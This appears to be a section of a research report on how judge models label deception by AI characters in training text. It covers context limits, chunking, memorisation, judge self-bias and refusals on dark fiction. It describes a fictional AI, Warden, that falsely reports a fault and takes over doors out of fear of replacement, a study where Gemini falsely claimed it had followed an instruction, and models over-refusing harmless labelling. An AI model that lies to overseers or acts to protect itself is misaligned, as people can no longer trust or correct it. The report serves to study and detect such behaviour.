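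A model can recognise what kind of text it is reading and still absorb the content. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B came to believe false facts after training on synthetic documents that contained them. Yet it had rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as much so as documents that opened with an explicit warning. Behaviour may work differently from factual beliefs, but the result makes it risky to assume that a model will disregard a deceptive AI's example because the story is obviously fiction or the author obviously disapproves.

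The most direct way to separate these possibilities is to write approving, neutral and condemning versions of the same story, with the AI's words and actions unchanged, and train a separate copy of a model on each. The method in *Story Imprinting* would need little change, since it generates the dialogue first and adds the narration afterwards. Doing the same with natural documents is harder, because a team would first have to find texts that show similar behaviour but differ in stance, and it could not search for them if a single label combined the two.

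## Does the judge model read enough of the document to see intent?

The evidence that Warden lied comes on the last page of the story. To label the story correctly, a judge model has to receive that page and connect it with the fault report near the start. It can fail if it can't accept enough text, if the labelling pipeline (the software that prepares documents and passes them to the model) doesn't send it enough, or if it doesn't connect passages that are far apart. For a story of about 8,000 tokens, the pipeline is the most likely cause of a wrong label. For a full novel, connecting distant passages can be as much of a problem as the pipeline.

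### What the model can accept and what it receives

A model's context window is the most text it can handle at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens for all four of its current models, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for its two latest. The window also has to hold the model's output, so the input limit can be a little lower. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so that limit is at least 550,000 words, longer than all but a few novels. The Warden story would fill less than 1% of it.

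A classifier built to label a whole corpus may receive far less text. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon researchers trained to sort web pages, using a numerical summary of at most 512 tokens. If a pipeline sent such a classifier the first 512 tokens of the Warden story, it would get about 6% of the text, containing only a routine fault report. It could correctly label that passage "no deception" and miss the deception later in the story.

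The researchers limited how much of each document the classifier reads to make it faster. It processed documents 50 times as fast as a small language model they had trained for the same task. Its accuracy was 2.1% lower on timeliness (how quickly a page goes out of date), 2.6% lower on how closely a page is tied to one culture, and 17.4% lower on detailed document type. Varshney and colleagues explain that the opening paragraphs are usually enough to judge the first two properties, while document type depends on the full text. The two classifiers also differ in design, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap. Still, intent is probably more like document type than timeliness, since writers often hold back a character's motives.

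Reading only the opening does much less harm to the labels of ordinary web pages. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labelled 23.6 billion documents containing 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 tokens each on average, so the first 512 tokens cover about half of a page of average length. The errors therefore fall mostly on long documents, including the fiction in which an AI has the most text in which to hide something. A team that measured accuracy on a random sample of pages would hardly notice these errors.

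*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a similar shortcut on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers showed o4-mini the first three exchanges of each conversation and asked whether the user wanted fiction, fan fiction or sexually explicit material. On 300 conversations that all three researchers had also labelled, the model identified 94% of the requests for fiction and 85% of those for fan fiction, but only 69% of those for explicit material. It may have missed more of the explicit requests because users tend to ask for a story at once, while the story may turn explicit only later. But the model may also have used a different standard for what counts as explicit, and the researchers agreed less about explicit material (kappa 0.80) than about fiction (0.90). Checking where the explicit material began in the conversations the model missed would help to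 separate these explanations.

Cost is a weaker reason for cutting documents short than it used to be. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for tasks such as classification, starts at $0.10 per million input tokens, so reading the whole Warden story would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Reading all 24 trillion tokens of Essential-Web would still cost $2.4 million, but a team studying AI characters can skip irrelevant documents such as recipes. If a keyword filter like the one Tice and colleagues used kept a tenth of a 500-billion-token corpus, reading the remaining 50 billion tokens in full would cost $5,000.

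Sending the codebook could cost more than sending the documents. If those 50 billion tokens came from 50 million documents, including a 2,000-token codebook with each one would add 100 billion tokens, or $10,000. Cutting every document to 512 tokens would save about half of the $5,000 spent on documents but nothing on the codebook. Caching, in which the provider stores repeated text and charges less for it, would save more. OpenAI, for example, charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached text.

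### Reading a story in pieces

A team that can't send the judge whole documents could send a few passages from different parts of each one. Suppose it divides the Warden story into 20 passages of 400 tokens, with the fault report in the first and the revelation in the last. A random sample of five passages has a 25% chance of including the last one and about a 5% chance of including both the first and the last. Always sending the first and last passages would work for this story, but it would miss the revelation in a story where it comes halfway through.

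Labelling every passage, or chunk, separately covers the whole text, but the team then needs a rule for combining the labels. The obvious rule is to call a document deceptive if any chunk is. Suppose the judge model wrongly flags 2% of chunks that contain no deception. If the errors are independent, this rule would mislabel 33% of innocent stories that are 20 chunks long (1 − 0.98²⁰). Errors probably cluster, because a sinister tone can run through a whole story. Clustering would lower the figure, but not below 2%.

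The problem is worse for longer documents. A novel of 100,000 tokens has 250 such chunks, and under the same assumptions the rule would flag more than 99% of innocent novels. These false positives would add to the total for the corpus, and they would also make deception appear far more common in novels than in news articles simply because novels are longer.

Requiring two positive chunks would cut the share of innocent 20-chunk stories flagged from 33% to 6%, but it would also miss most stories like Warden's, where a single chunk holds the decisive evidence. If the judge model recognises that chunk 80% of the time, the any-chunk rule catches 86% of such stories, including a few flagged only because of a false alarm in another chunk. The two-chunk rule catches only 27%, and only when there is a false alarm in another chunk.

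Neither rule helps if no single chunk shows the deception. Suppose the last page contains only a maintenance log with the entry "airlock 3, no fault found". A judge model that saw only this chunk would have no reason to flag it, because the entry reveals the deception only to a reader who knows what Warden told the crew.

Combining evidence from each chunk would be better than combining verdicts. The model could take notes on what the AI told people, what it did and what the text revealed about its knowledge. A second call could then label the document from all the notes. This works only if the notes include the fault report, which looks unimportant when the model first reads it. Asking for every factual claim the AI makes, instead of only the suspicious ones, should help.

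Another option is to have a model summarise the whole story and give the judge model the summary to label. Because the summariser's input includes the ending, it can identify the fault report as important. But its wording may also decide the label, which is the judge model's job. "Warden invents a fault to gain control of the doors" and "Warden, fearing replacement, takes over the doors after a fault" are both plausible one-line summaries, and they lead to different labels. Another risk is that the summariser tones down dark material.

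Judge models can also give the wrong label after finding the right evidence. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect invented content in summaries of novels. In one of its examples, the judge model correctly identified an invented event in its explanation but gave the summary a score of 3, which means no invented content. A team can catch such mistakes by asking for a reason with each label and checking that the two match.

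### Connecting the first page with the last

Sending the whole story avoids these problems if the model can use all of it. Google's *Long context* reports that Gemini retrieves information from its context window with more than 99% accuracy. Retrieval means finding something in the text, such as the sentence revealing that the airlock worked. To label the story, a model also has to see how that sentence changes the meaning of a report thousands of words earlier.

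*Narrative World Model* (2026), a paper on memory systems for writers of long fiction, includes a test question about a novel that reveals a character's intent only in a later chapter. The first chapter attributes the main character's childhood obesity to a hormone prescribed by mistake. In chapter 11, an antagonist confesses that the prescription was sabotage, meant to spoil the character's marriage prospects. A coder who had read only the first chapter would record an accident.

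In tests on long fiction, models became less reliable as the text got longer. *NovelHopQA* (2025) asked seven models 4,000 questions about passages of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens from novels. Accuracy fell as the passages grew longer and as the questions required linking more pieces of information. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a test by Hamilton and colleagues in which none of seven frontier models stayed stable beyond 64,000 tokens. The test asked them to summarise the plot, describe the story's world and work out how much time had passed.

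These tests measure how well models follow a plot, which is necessary but not sufficient for labeling deception. The models tested are also older than today's, which may do considerably better. A current model should have little trouble following the Warden story, which is an eighth as long as the shortest texts in *NovelHopQA*. Nobody seems to have checked deception labels on a text that long, though, and the texts in Brei and colleagues' test of unreliable narrators were far shorter.

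The usual alternative to giving a model a whole novel is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the text and passes only the most relevant parts to the model. *SagaScale* (2026) compared the two approaches with 12 models on novels that averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English. Giving the model the full text could beat retrieval by a large margin, although most of the models, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, still struggled with such long texts. Letting a model run its own searches removed much of the weakness of simple retrieval.

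Searching probably works worse for detecting deception than for answering ordinary questions about a plot. A search for "the AI lies to the crew" might miss Warden's fault report, because a successful lie reads like an honest report. A model that ran its own searches could find the last page first and then look for Warden's earlier statements about the airlock, but only if something on that page gave it a reason to look.

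A team that wants to label novels can test fairly cheaply how well a judge model follows long plots. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes an automated test of how well models understand whole books. The test's results agreed with experts more than 90% of the time. It outperformed crowd workers at a twenty-fifth of the cost. The test covers recall and faithfulness to the text, so the team would have to add its own questions about what characters knew and wanted.

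### Does more context improve deception labels?

The most direct evidence comes from *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied deception by language models. One model played a business consultant working through 14 connected tasks for a start-up, and another played its supervisor. Unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw funding, put the consultant under pressure. Afterwards, a judge model (GPT-5) labelled each round as deceptive or not and scored the severity from 0 to 4.

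One of their cases shows why earlier rounds matter. In round 8, the supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the round whenever it cited a document from an earlier one. In round 10, Gemini said it had "internalized" the requirements for tracing its sources, then cited an earlier document without naming the round. A judge that reads only round 10 can tell that this claim was false, because the round lists the documents supplied for it and includes the supervisor's complaint about the citation. The judge needs round 8 to see that Gemini had already been given an explicit instruction to name the round, which makes an innocent slip less likely.

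For four of the models, Xu and colleagues compared a judge that saw the full history with one that saw only the step after each event.

| Model playing the consultant | Deception rate, single step | Deception rate, full history | Severity when deceptive, single step | Severity when deceptive, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% | 2.06 | 1.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% | 2.31 | 2.52 |
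| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 70.5% | 79.3% | 2.48 | 2.80 |

The full-history judge found more deception than the single-step judge in all four models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and rated it as more severe in three of them. The differences in rate for Gemini and DeepSeek V3.1 are small enough to be due to chance. The two judges may also have labelled different rounds. The full-history rates match those the paper reports for all rounds, while the single-step judge labelled only steps that followed an event.

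Some of the full-history judge's extra findings could be honest mistakes mislabelled as lies, because longer records contain more inconsistencies and the judge was instructed to look for contradictions between rounds. To check its labels, three experts labelled 155 rounds from 10 complete runs. Agreement between the judge and the experts was respectable, with a kappa of 0.732, but the paper reports no human labels for the single-step judge, so we don't know which of the two judges was closer to the experts.

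A closer check of one 16-round run suggests that the full-history judge may flag slightly too much. Its label differed from a human expert's in one round, where the consultant cited a source for a measure and then proposed a target for it that was not in the source. The judge labeled this as falsification, but the expert considered it an ordinary suggestion. In other rounds, the judge correctly labeled a small arithmetic error as innocent and a tenfold exaggeration backed by a false formula as deception.

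The expert needed three hours for those 16 rounds. At that pace, three people each labelling 10 runs would need about 90 hours in total, which helps explain why reference labels for long documents are scarce. The results come from business reports written by models under pressure. Fiction adds narrators and deliberately withheld information, so reading the whole document could help more there, but nobody has measured this.

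### Labelling a famous work from memory

A judge model can also draw on information from outside the document. Given only the opening of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a model might label HAL 9000 as deceptive because it has memorised the plot. *PRELUDE* (2025), a test of how well models understand long stories, warns that models memorise popular texts and can answer questions about them without understanding them. A pipeline that reads only openings could therefore label famous novels accurately but fail on obscure stories like Warden's.

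In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) deliberately relied on a language model's memory. To collect ethical dilemmas for testing AI systems, they asked the model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The model then described the important moments in each work and what the AI did, and generated alternative actions. This produced 9,056 questions based on 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books, without the researchers processing the works themselves.

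They acknowledge that some of the scenes are wrong. In the model's account of *The Terminator*, the AI system Skynet launches a nuclear strike to protect the planet's future, but in the film it does so because it sees humans as a threat to itself. Mistakes about motive matter most for a label that depends on intent.

The human checks mainly measured which actions people approve of, not whether the scenes happened as described. Three people judged whether 264 possible answers to 51 of the questions, drawn from six works, were desirable. The researchers also reviewed some of the actions that the model attributed to the original AI, and removed the attribution where it did not match the story. They argue that their purpose does not require exact accuracy, which is reasonable because an invented dilemma can test a model's ethics as well as a scene from the story can.

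Accuracy matters more when the paper describes science fiction itself. A language model tagged the reasons for bad decisions by AIs in 13,058 moments from 783 works. It attributed 14.8% of them to misinterpreted instructions and 5.1% to self-preservation. These figures describe a model's recollection of the works, so they aren't a substitute for statistics about training documents. Mistakes like the one about Skynet could make self-preservation look rarer than it is.

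A label in a pretraining corpus has to describe the document itself, which might be a single chapter in which HAL has done nothing wrong yet, or a parody in which HAL opens the doors. A judge model that relies on its memory of the original film could label both as if they were that film. A team could test for this by changing the names and the ending of a well-known story and checking whether the label matches the new text. Sermanet and colleagues left out the characters' original names for a similar reason, though they note that some scenes may still be recognisable.

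Teams can also require the judge model to quote the passage that supports each label, then use a text search to confirm that the quotation appears in the document. This would catch a label based on a scene that isn't in the document, but not one where the model quotes a harmless line and supplies the motive from memory. Stories published after the model's training data ends are a cleaner test. OpenAI gives cut-off dates of 18 May and 1 June 2026 for its two latest models, so neither should have memorised a story that first appeared this autumn.

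## Does being an AI change how a judge model labels AI characters?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a judge model labels an AI character differently from a human character who does the same thing. Related experiments show that language models change their judgements when told that an AI, or the model itself, is involved. Some of these changes favour AI and others disfavour it, so we can't use them to predict which way the labels for a story like Warden's would move.

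Post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful AI assistant, which could bias how it labels AI characters. It might excuse Warden because Warden is an AI too. It might instead condemn Warden to distance itself, since developers train assistants to reject deception. Or it might assume that Warden shares its trained motives and took over the doors to protect the crew. Excusing Warden and assuming good motives would both lower the number of deception labels, but only a judge that assumes good motives would fail to recognize the lie and take it for a mistake.

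Researchers have studied three effects that are easy to confuse: a model may prefer text that it wrote, favour its own name or maker, or treat AIs as a group differently from people. Warden is an invented computer, so only a general attitude to AIs should affect how a judge labels it. A preference for its own name could affect how a judge labels a news report about ChatGPT or Claude, and a preference for its own writing could affect how it labels synthetic documents like those that Tice and colleagues generated.

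### Where a model's self-description comes from

A judge can identify with Warden only if it has some description of itself as an AI. Šekrst (2026, *Who Put the I in AI?*) traced where such descriptions come from, using small open models whose training text and intermediate versions were public. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile, a pretraining corpus of 383 billion tokens. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in the later Dolma corpus and 2,664 times per billion in a set of example dialogues for fine-tuning.

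The models' output changed in the same way. Before post-training, a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 often wrote about AIs in the third person but seldom wrote as one. When it did, the prompt had usually asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Post-training raised the share of continuations in which it wrote as an AI from 1.8% to about 34%.

That self-description depended heavily on the format of the prompt. When Šekrst removed the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share fell to about 5%. Even with the template, the finished model didn't describe itself consistently. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs through a park.

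These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and today's judge models may describe themselves much more consistently. But if the format still matters, the same model could label a document differently depending on whether it is presented in a chat or as plain text. A small classifier like those Johnson and colleagues trained has no self-description, but it could still learn a bias from the larger model's labels.

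### The judge's own writing

In a study of customer complaints, every judge model favoured its own family most. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, had seven models act as service agents and four models score the conversations. Some judges give higher scores than others, so the researchers put all the scores on a common scale and compared each judge's scores with the average of the other three. Llama 3.3 70B scored Llama's conversations 0.27 standard deviations higher than the other judges did. The figure was 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. The bias made little difference to the ranking, since all four judges put GPT-5 first and DeepSeek second.

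Favouritism is only one possible reason a model rates its own writing highly. A model that gives short apologies high marks will probably write short apologies too, and so rate its own work well without recognising it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then rated the selections, including their own, without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

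Telling the judges who had made a selection had a much clearer effect. Among selections of similar quality, those labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those attributed to "another language model", regardless of who had made them. Compared with giving no label, eight of the ten judges gave higher scores when the selection was labeled as their own, and eight gave lower scores when it was attributed to another model. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the question, so it is risky to predict how the bias would affect a deception label.

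Models also rate actions as safer and more correct when those actions are attributed to them, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). The effect was strongest when a model acted and gave its rating in the same turn. A team that labels chat transcripts should therefore present them as quoted documents, not as the judge's own earlier messages.

Most training documents were written by people, so a judge model's preference for its own writing should rarely affect its labels. The risk is greater when the same model writes synthetic stories and labels them.

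### The judge's own name

A model's preference for its own name can follow whatever name the prompt gives it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and wrote one of them after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On its public website, GPT-4o's choices favoured its own name at least 90% of the time. The preference vanished when the researchers used the API, the interface for programmers, where nothing told the model what it was.

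They then gave GPT-4o an identity by adding one line to the prompt. The table shows how often it favoured GPT by matching GPT with a pleasant word or its rival with an unpleasant one.

| What the prompt told GPT-4o | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 53% | 51% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less completely. Its preference for Gemini over Claude fell from 90% to 12% when the prompt identified it as Claude. Its preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 99% to 56%, close to chance, when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT. The assigned identity also affected preferences between companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time as "ChatGPT" and 10% as "Gemini".

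One of the experiments comes closer to labelling, because models rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When assigned the identity "ChatGPT", GPT-4o gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When assigned "Gemini", it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Across similar tests with chatbots, security software and job candidates, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased only reduced the rate at which their answers favoured that option from 65.6% to 64.9%.

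Rating a product is different from deciding whether a document shows an AI lying, and both models are now old. The differences in the ratings were small, although a small difference can change a yes-or-no label in a borderline case. A team can check for the problem by relabelling just a few hundred news reports with the model names changed. It should also keep the judge's identity out of the prompt, though a current model may know its own name anyway.

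### AIs as a group

Models seem to judge writing less favorably when it is labeled as AI-written. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. Evaluators chose the passage that better fitted the style. Without labels, 13 models chose GPT-4's version about half the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were swapped, a difference of 34.3 percentage points. The difference for 556 human participants was 13.7 points.

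Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned this prejudice from people. If so, a judge model that condemned AI characters might only be repeating a common human attitude, even if it seemed to be distancing itself from a bad AI. The low scores that Chae and colleagues found for "another language model" fit the same pattern, but their experiment had no "human" label for comparison.

In an experiment on group pressure, language models were slightly more likely to follow other participants who were labelled as AIs. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group label and 17.4% of the time when the prompt called them AI assistants. With human participants the rate was 11.8%, not significantly different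 from the rate with no label. A judge that trusts AIs a little more might be more likely to believe Warden's fault report.

But that extra trust may have little to do with being an AI. When Soffer and colleagues assigned both the model and the other participants to a meaningless "Group Blue", the rate rose almost as much, to 16.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate for unlabelled participants, and AI participants no longer had significantly more influence. It would be sensible to let a judge model reason before it gives a label.

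Models also favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, had 11 models estimate salaries from short job descriptions. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real salaries for the matched jobs differed by less than 3%. Inflated salary estimates are very weak evidence of how a model would judge a lie, but changing only one detail would also work well for testing how models label AI characters.

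### The agent-swap test

A direct test would have the judge label several versions of each story, identical except for who acts, in separate conversations. The agent would be a human, an unnamed AI, or an AI with the judge's own name, a rival model's name or an invented name. Comparing the versions would separate favouritism towards a name from a general attitude to AIs. Reluctance to give harsh labels overall, or a definition of deception that differs from the codebook's, should affect all the versions and so largely cancel out in the comparison.

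Suppose the team compares the human and AI versions of 500 stories. The judge gives both versions the same label in 445 pairs. It labels only the human version deceptive in 40 pairs and only the AI version in 15. The AI versions therefore receive the label less often by (40 − 15) / 500, or 5 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the 55 pairs with different labels could easily have split this unevenly by chance:

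(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4

If it made no difference whether the agent was a human or an AI, a test statistic of 11.4 or higher would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 2 to 8 points. If the judge labelled 200 of the human versions deceptive, it would label 175 of the AI versions deceptive, an eighth fewer.

Inconsistent labelling makes a shift harder to detect. If another 100 pairs received different labels at random, 50 in each direction, the shift would still be 5 points, but the test statistic would fall to 4.0. Labelling some versions twice would show how often the judge gives the same text different labels.

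Replacing the AI with a human changes the meaning of some stories. Warden fears replacement, which may mean being switched off for a computer but means losing a job for a human officer. The officer might also be allowed to control the doors when the computer isn't, which would change the correct label for covert power-seeking. The test works best when either agent could commit the act, such as hiding a mistake or inventing an excuse, and both jobs have the same stated limits.

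The judge's separate answers about what the agent knew and wanted would help explain any shift in its labels. If the judge calls a false statement an honest mistake more often when the character is an AI, it may be assuming the AI has good motives. If it agrees that the AI knew the truth and meant to mislead but still doesn't label the statement deceptive, it is excusing the AI.

Even a clear shift would not show that the judge's identity caused it. The team could repeat the test with prompts that describe the judge as an AI assistant, as a human editor or with no identity at all, much as Lehr and colleagues did with model names. If the shift stayed the same under all three prompts, it would more likely come from the model's training text about AIs than from how it describes itself.

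### People judge machines differently too

Human coders may also apply a different standard to machines, and there is direct evidence that people do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people in the UK and US read about an AI and a human who together caused bank accounts to be hacked. One group read a version in which the human gave the instructions, and another read one with the roles reversed. Participants rated each agent's blame from 0 to 100.

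| What the agent did | Average blame for an AI | Average blame for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked accounts on the other's orders | 47 | 87 |
| Told the other only to make money | 26 | 50 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make money | 74 | 94 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role. A coder can blame an AI less and still record that it lied, but participants also rated how far each agent could foresee the outcome, which is closer to the judgement about knowledge that a deception label needs. An agent that hacked accounts under orders scored 52 for foreseeability if it was an AI and 76 if it was a human.

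The direction of this bias varies between studies. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than the humans involved. They also cite *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), which found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. A coder who has just read about a murderous robot may therefore judge the next AI more harshly, so each coder should get the documents in a different random order.

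A gap between a judge model and human coders is hard to interpret when the coders may hold AI and human characters to different standards. Suppose the judge labels 40% of both the AI and the human versions of the same documents deceptive, while the coders label 40% of the human versions and 33% of the AI versions deceptive. A team that had only the AI versions would conclude that the judge was seven points too harsh. With both versions, it could see that only the coders had changed their standard.

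It can be reasonable to label the same act differently when an AI does it. A false fault report from a computer is more likely to be a malfunction than the same report from an engineer, so a careful coder might call the computer's report a mistake and the engineer's a lie. To distinguish this reasoning from bias, the team could write half the stories so that the text states what the agent knew and wanted. The codebook would require the same label for an AI and a person in those stories, so the judge or a coder who labelled them differently would be making an error. In the other stories, different labels would show that the labeller makes different assumptions about machines and people, and the team would have to specify in the codebook whether that is allowed.

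## Do safety-trained models refuse or soften labels on dark fiction?

A judge model can also mislabel a story because it is violent or disturbing, whether its characters are AIs or people. Recent models seem to refuse very few harmless requests, but nobody appears to have measured how often they refuse to label violent fiction, and dark fiction about AI is untested. Softened labels, which are milder than the story warrants, may be the bigger problem because they look like correct ones. The best evidence on softened labels comes from small or older models that labelled social media posts.

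### Refusals, blocks and wrong labels

A darker version of the Warden story could have the computer use the door controls to suffocate a crew member. A request to label that version could go wrong in five ways.

| What happens | What the team receives | How the team could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's filter blocks the request | An empty answer | Check the response code |
| The model refuses | A sentence declining the task | Read or search the text |
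| The model gives an unusable answer | A warning, a plot summary or two labels at once | Accept only the permitted labels |
| The model softens the label | "Malfunction" instead of "strategic deception" | Compare with reference labels |
| The model over-flags | "Covert power-seeking" for an AI that openly did its job | Compare with reference labels |

An automated pipeline can easily miss blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when the company's safety filter declines a request, the result is a normal response with no content, not an error. A field in the response marks it as a refusal and usually gives a category. Anthropic also runs validation checks on inputs, including checks for copyright, and these return ordinary error codes. They could affect a team that submits whole novels.

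Three of the filter's categories could affect this kind of labelling even when a story contains no gore. The first covers help with cyberattacks, and a detailed account of Warden taking over the doors might resemble such help. The second covers help with developing competing AI models, and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The third covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, and a "reasoning" field in the output format can trigger it. A team that wants a reason for each label can ask for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

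### Why safety training affects classification

Safety training mostly teaches a model how to answer users' requests, and the model may learn to react to features that harmful requests share, such as violent words. A judge model may therefore refuse to label dark fiction, even though refusing to write "strategic deception" protects nobody when any disturbing material is already in the story. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program, as an example of a harmless request that looks harmful. A murder scene pasted below a codebook looks much more harmful than that request.

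Softening could come from the same training. If developers reward polite, balanced answers, a model may avoid harsh labels such as "deceptive" even when they are accurate. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) calls this social-desirability bias, meaning that the model gives the answer people would approve of instead of the one that best fits the text. The same bias can cause over-flagging, when a model calls harmless text harmful to avoid seeming permissive. A team therefore can't predict whether a model will soften labels or over-flag just from knowing that it has had safety training.

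### Opposite errors on the same tweets

Kotte tested three open 7-billion-parameter models: Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct. The models labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony, with 280 to 860 tweets per task. Each model did every task under each of four prompts. One was a plain instruction, one described the model as a responsible assistant committed to safety, one described it as a text-classification function, and one allowed it to reason briefly before answering.

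With the plain prompt, the models made very different errors on the two tasks that involved harmful language.

| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
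| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Zephyr missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets, while Mistral labeled most of the non-hateful tweets as hateful. Mistral labeled 75.2% of all tweets in the hate-speech test as hateful, compared with 43.0% in the reference labels.

Zephyr flagged exactly the right share of the 500 tweets as hateful, 43.0%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285. A team that checked only the total would have thought the labels were excellent. If it had then used the flagged tweets in a training experiment, almost a third of them would not have been hateful. The errors would also no longer cancel out in a collection with a different share of hateful tweets.

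None of the prompts fixed these problems for all three models. Brief reasoning cut Zephyr's miss rate on hate speech from 31.6% to 20.2% but slightly increased the other two models' miss rates. Telling Zephyr that it was a classification function made it miss more harmful tweets.

The study can't show that safety training caused the errors. The models differ in their original training data and in several stages of post-training, and Kotte had no versions without safety training for comparison. The prompt templates also name the categories without defining them, so the models may have used their own definitions of hate speech, as Casanova and colleagues found with toxicity. That would help explain why Mistral and Qwen over-flagged hate speech but missed a larger share of offensive tweets than the share of inoffensive tweets they wrongly flagged. The models also didn't always do worse on sensitive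 tasks. Their average F1 score was 0.71 on offensive language and 0.72 on irony, where neither label is awkward to give.

All three models are also far smaller than the best current judges, and a tweet gives much less context than a story, so these error rates don't carry over to training documents. Errors could still cancel in the same way there, because that depends only on arithmetic.

### Strong positions labelled as neutral

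All three models underestimated the share of tweets against abortion, which was 67.5% according to the reference labels. With the plain prompt, Zephyr labeled 27.9% of the tweets as against and the other two labeled 43.9%, and all three used the label "none" too often. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Mistral's figure was 37.1% with the safety prompt and 53.9% with brief reasoning. The second figure was the best result for any model, but it was still 13.6 points too low.

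Kotte calls this neutrality bias, though the evidence comes from only 280 tweets on one topic. Weak comprehension could produce the same pattern. People often imply a view without stating it, and a model that misses the implication will choose "none" even if it has no bias against reporting strong opinions.

*A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025), a University of Amsterdam study, looked for a link between neutral labels and the strength of a model's guardrails, or built-in safety measures. In Rogers and Zhang's earlier work, GPT-3.5 had labelled posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. It called most of them neutral, but experts who read them closely found most of them pro-Russian. Rogers and Zhang then gave the same posts and prompt to Llama-2, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon-7B. Previous tests had ranked these models by how often they refused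 to complete sentences that invited stereotypes.

All four models labelled most posts neutral. Llama, which had the strongest guardrails, did so most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, the same order as in the refusal tests. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. The differences in neutrality were also small. Falcon's guardrails were much weaker than the others', so if guardrails were the main cause, Falcon should have labelled clearly fewer posts neutral.

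Some of the disagreement may come from the definition of "neutral". The prompt defined neutral posts as factual updates that don't assign blame. One post reported that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. GPT-3.5 labelled it neutral, while the experts labelled it pro-Russian. The experts' label is reasonable because someone might share the post to help Russia, but the model's label fits the written definition. The same dispute could arise over a story that reports Warden's lie without comment, unless the codebook has separate fields for behaviour and stance.

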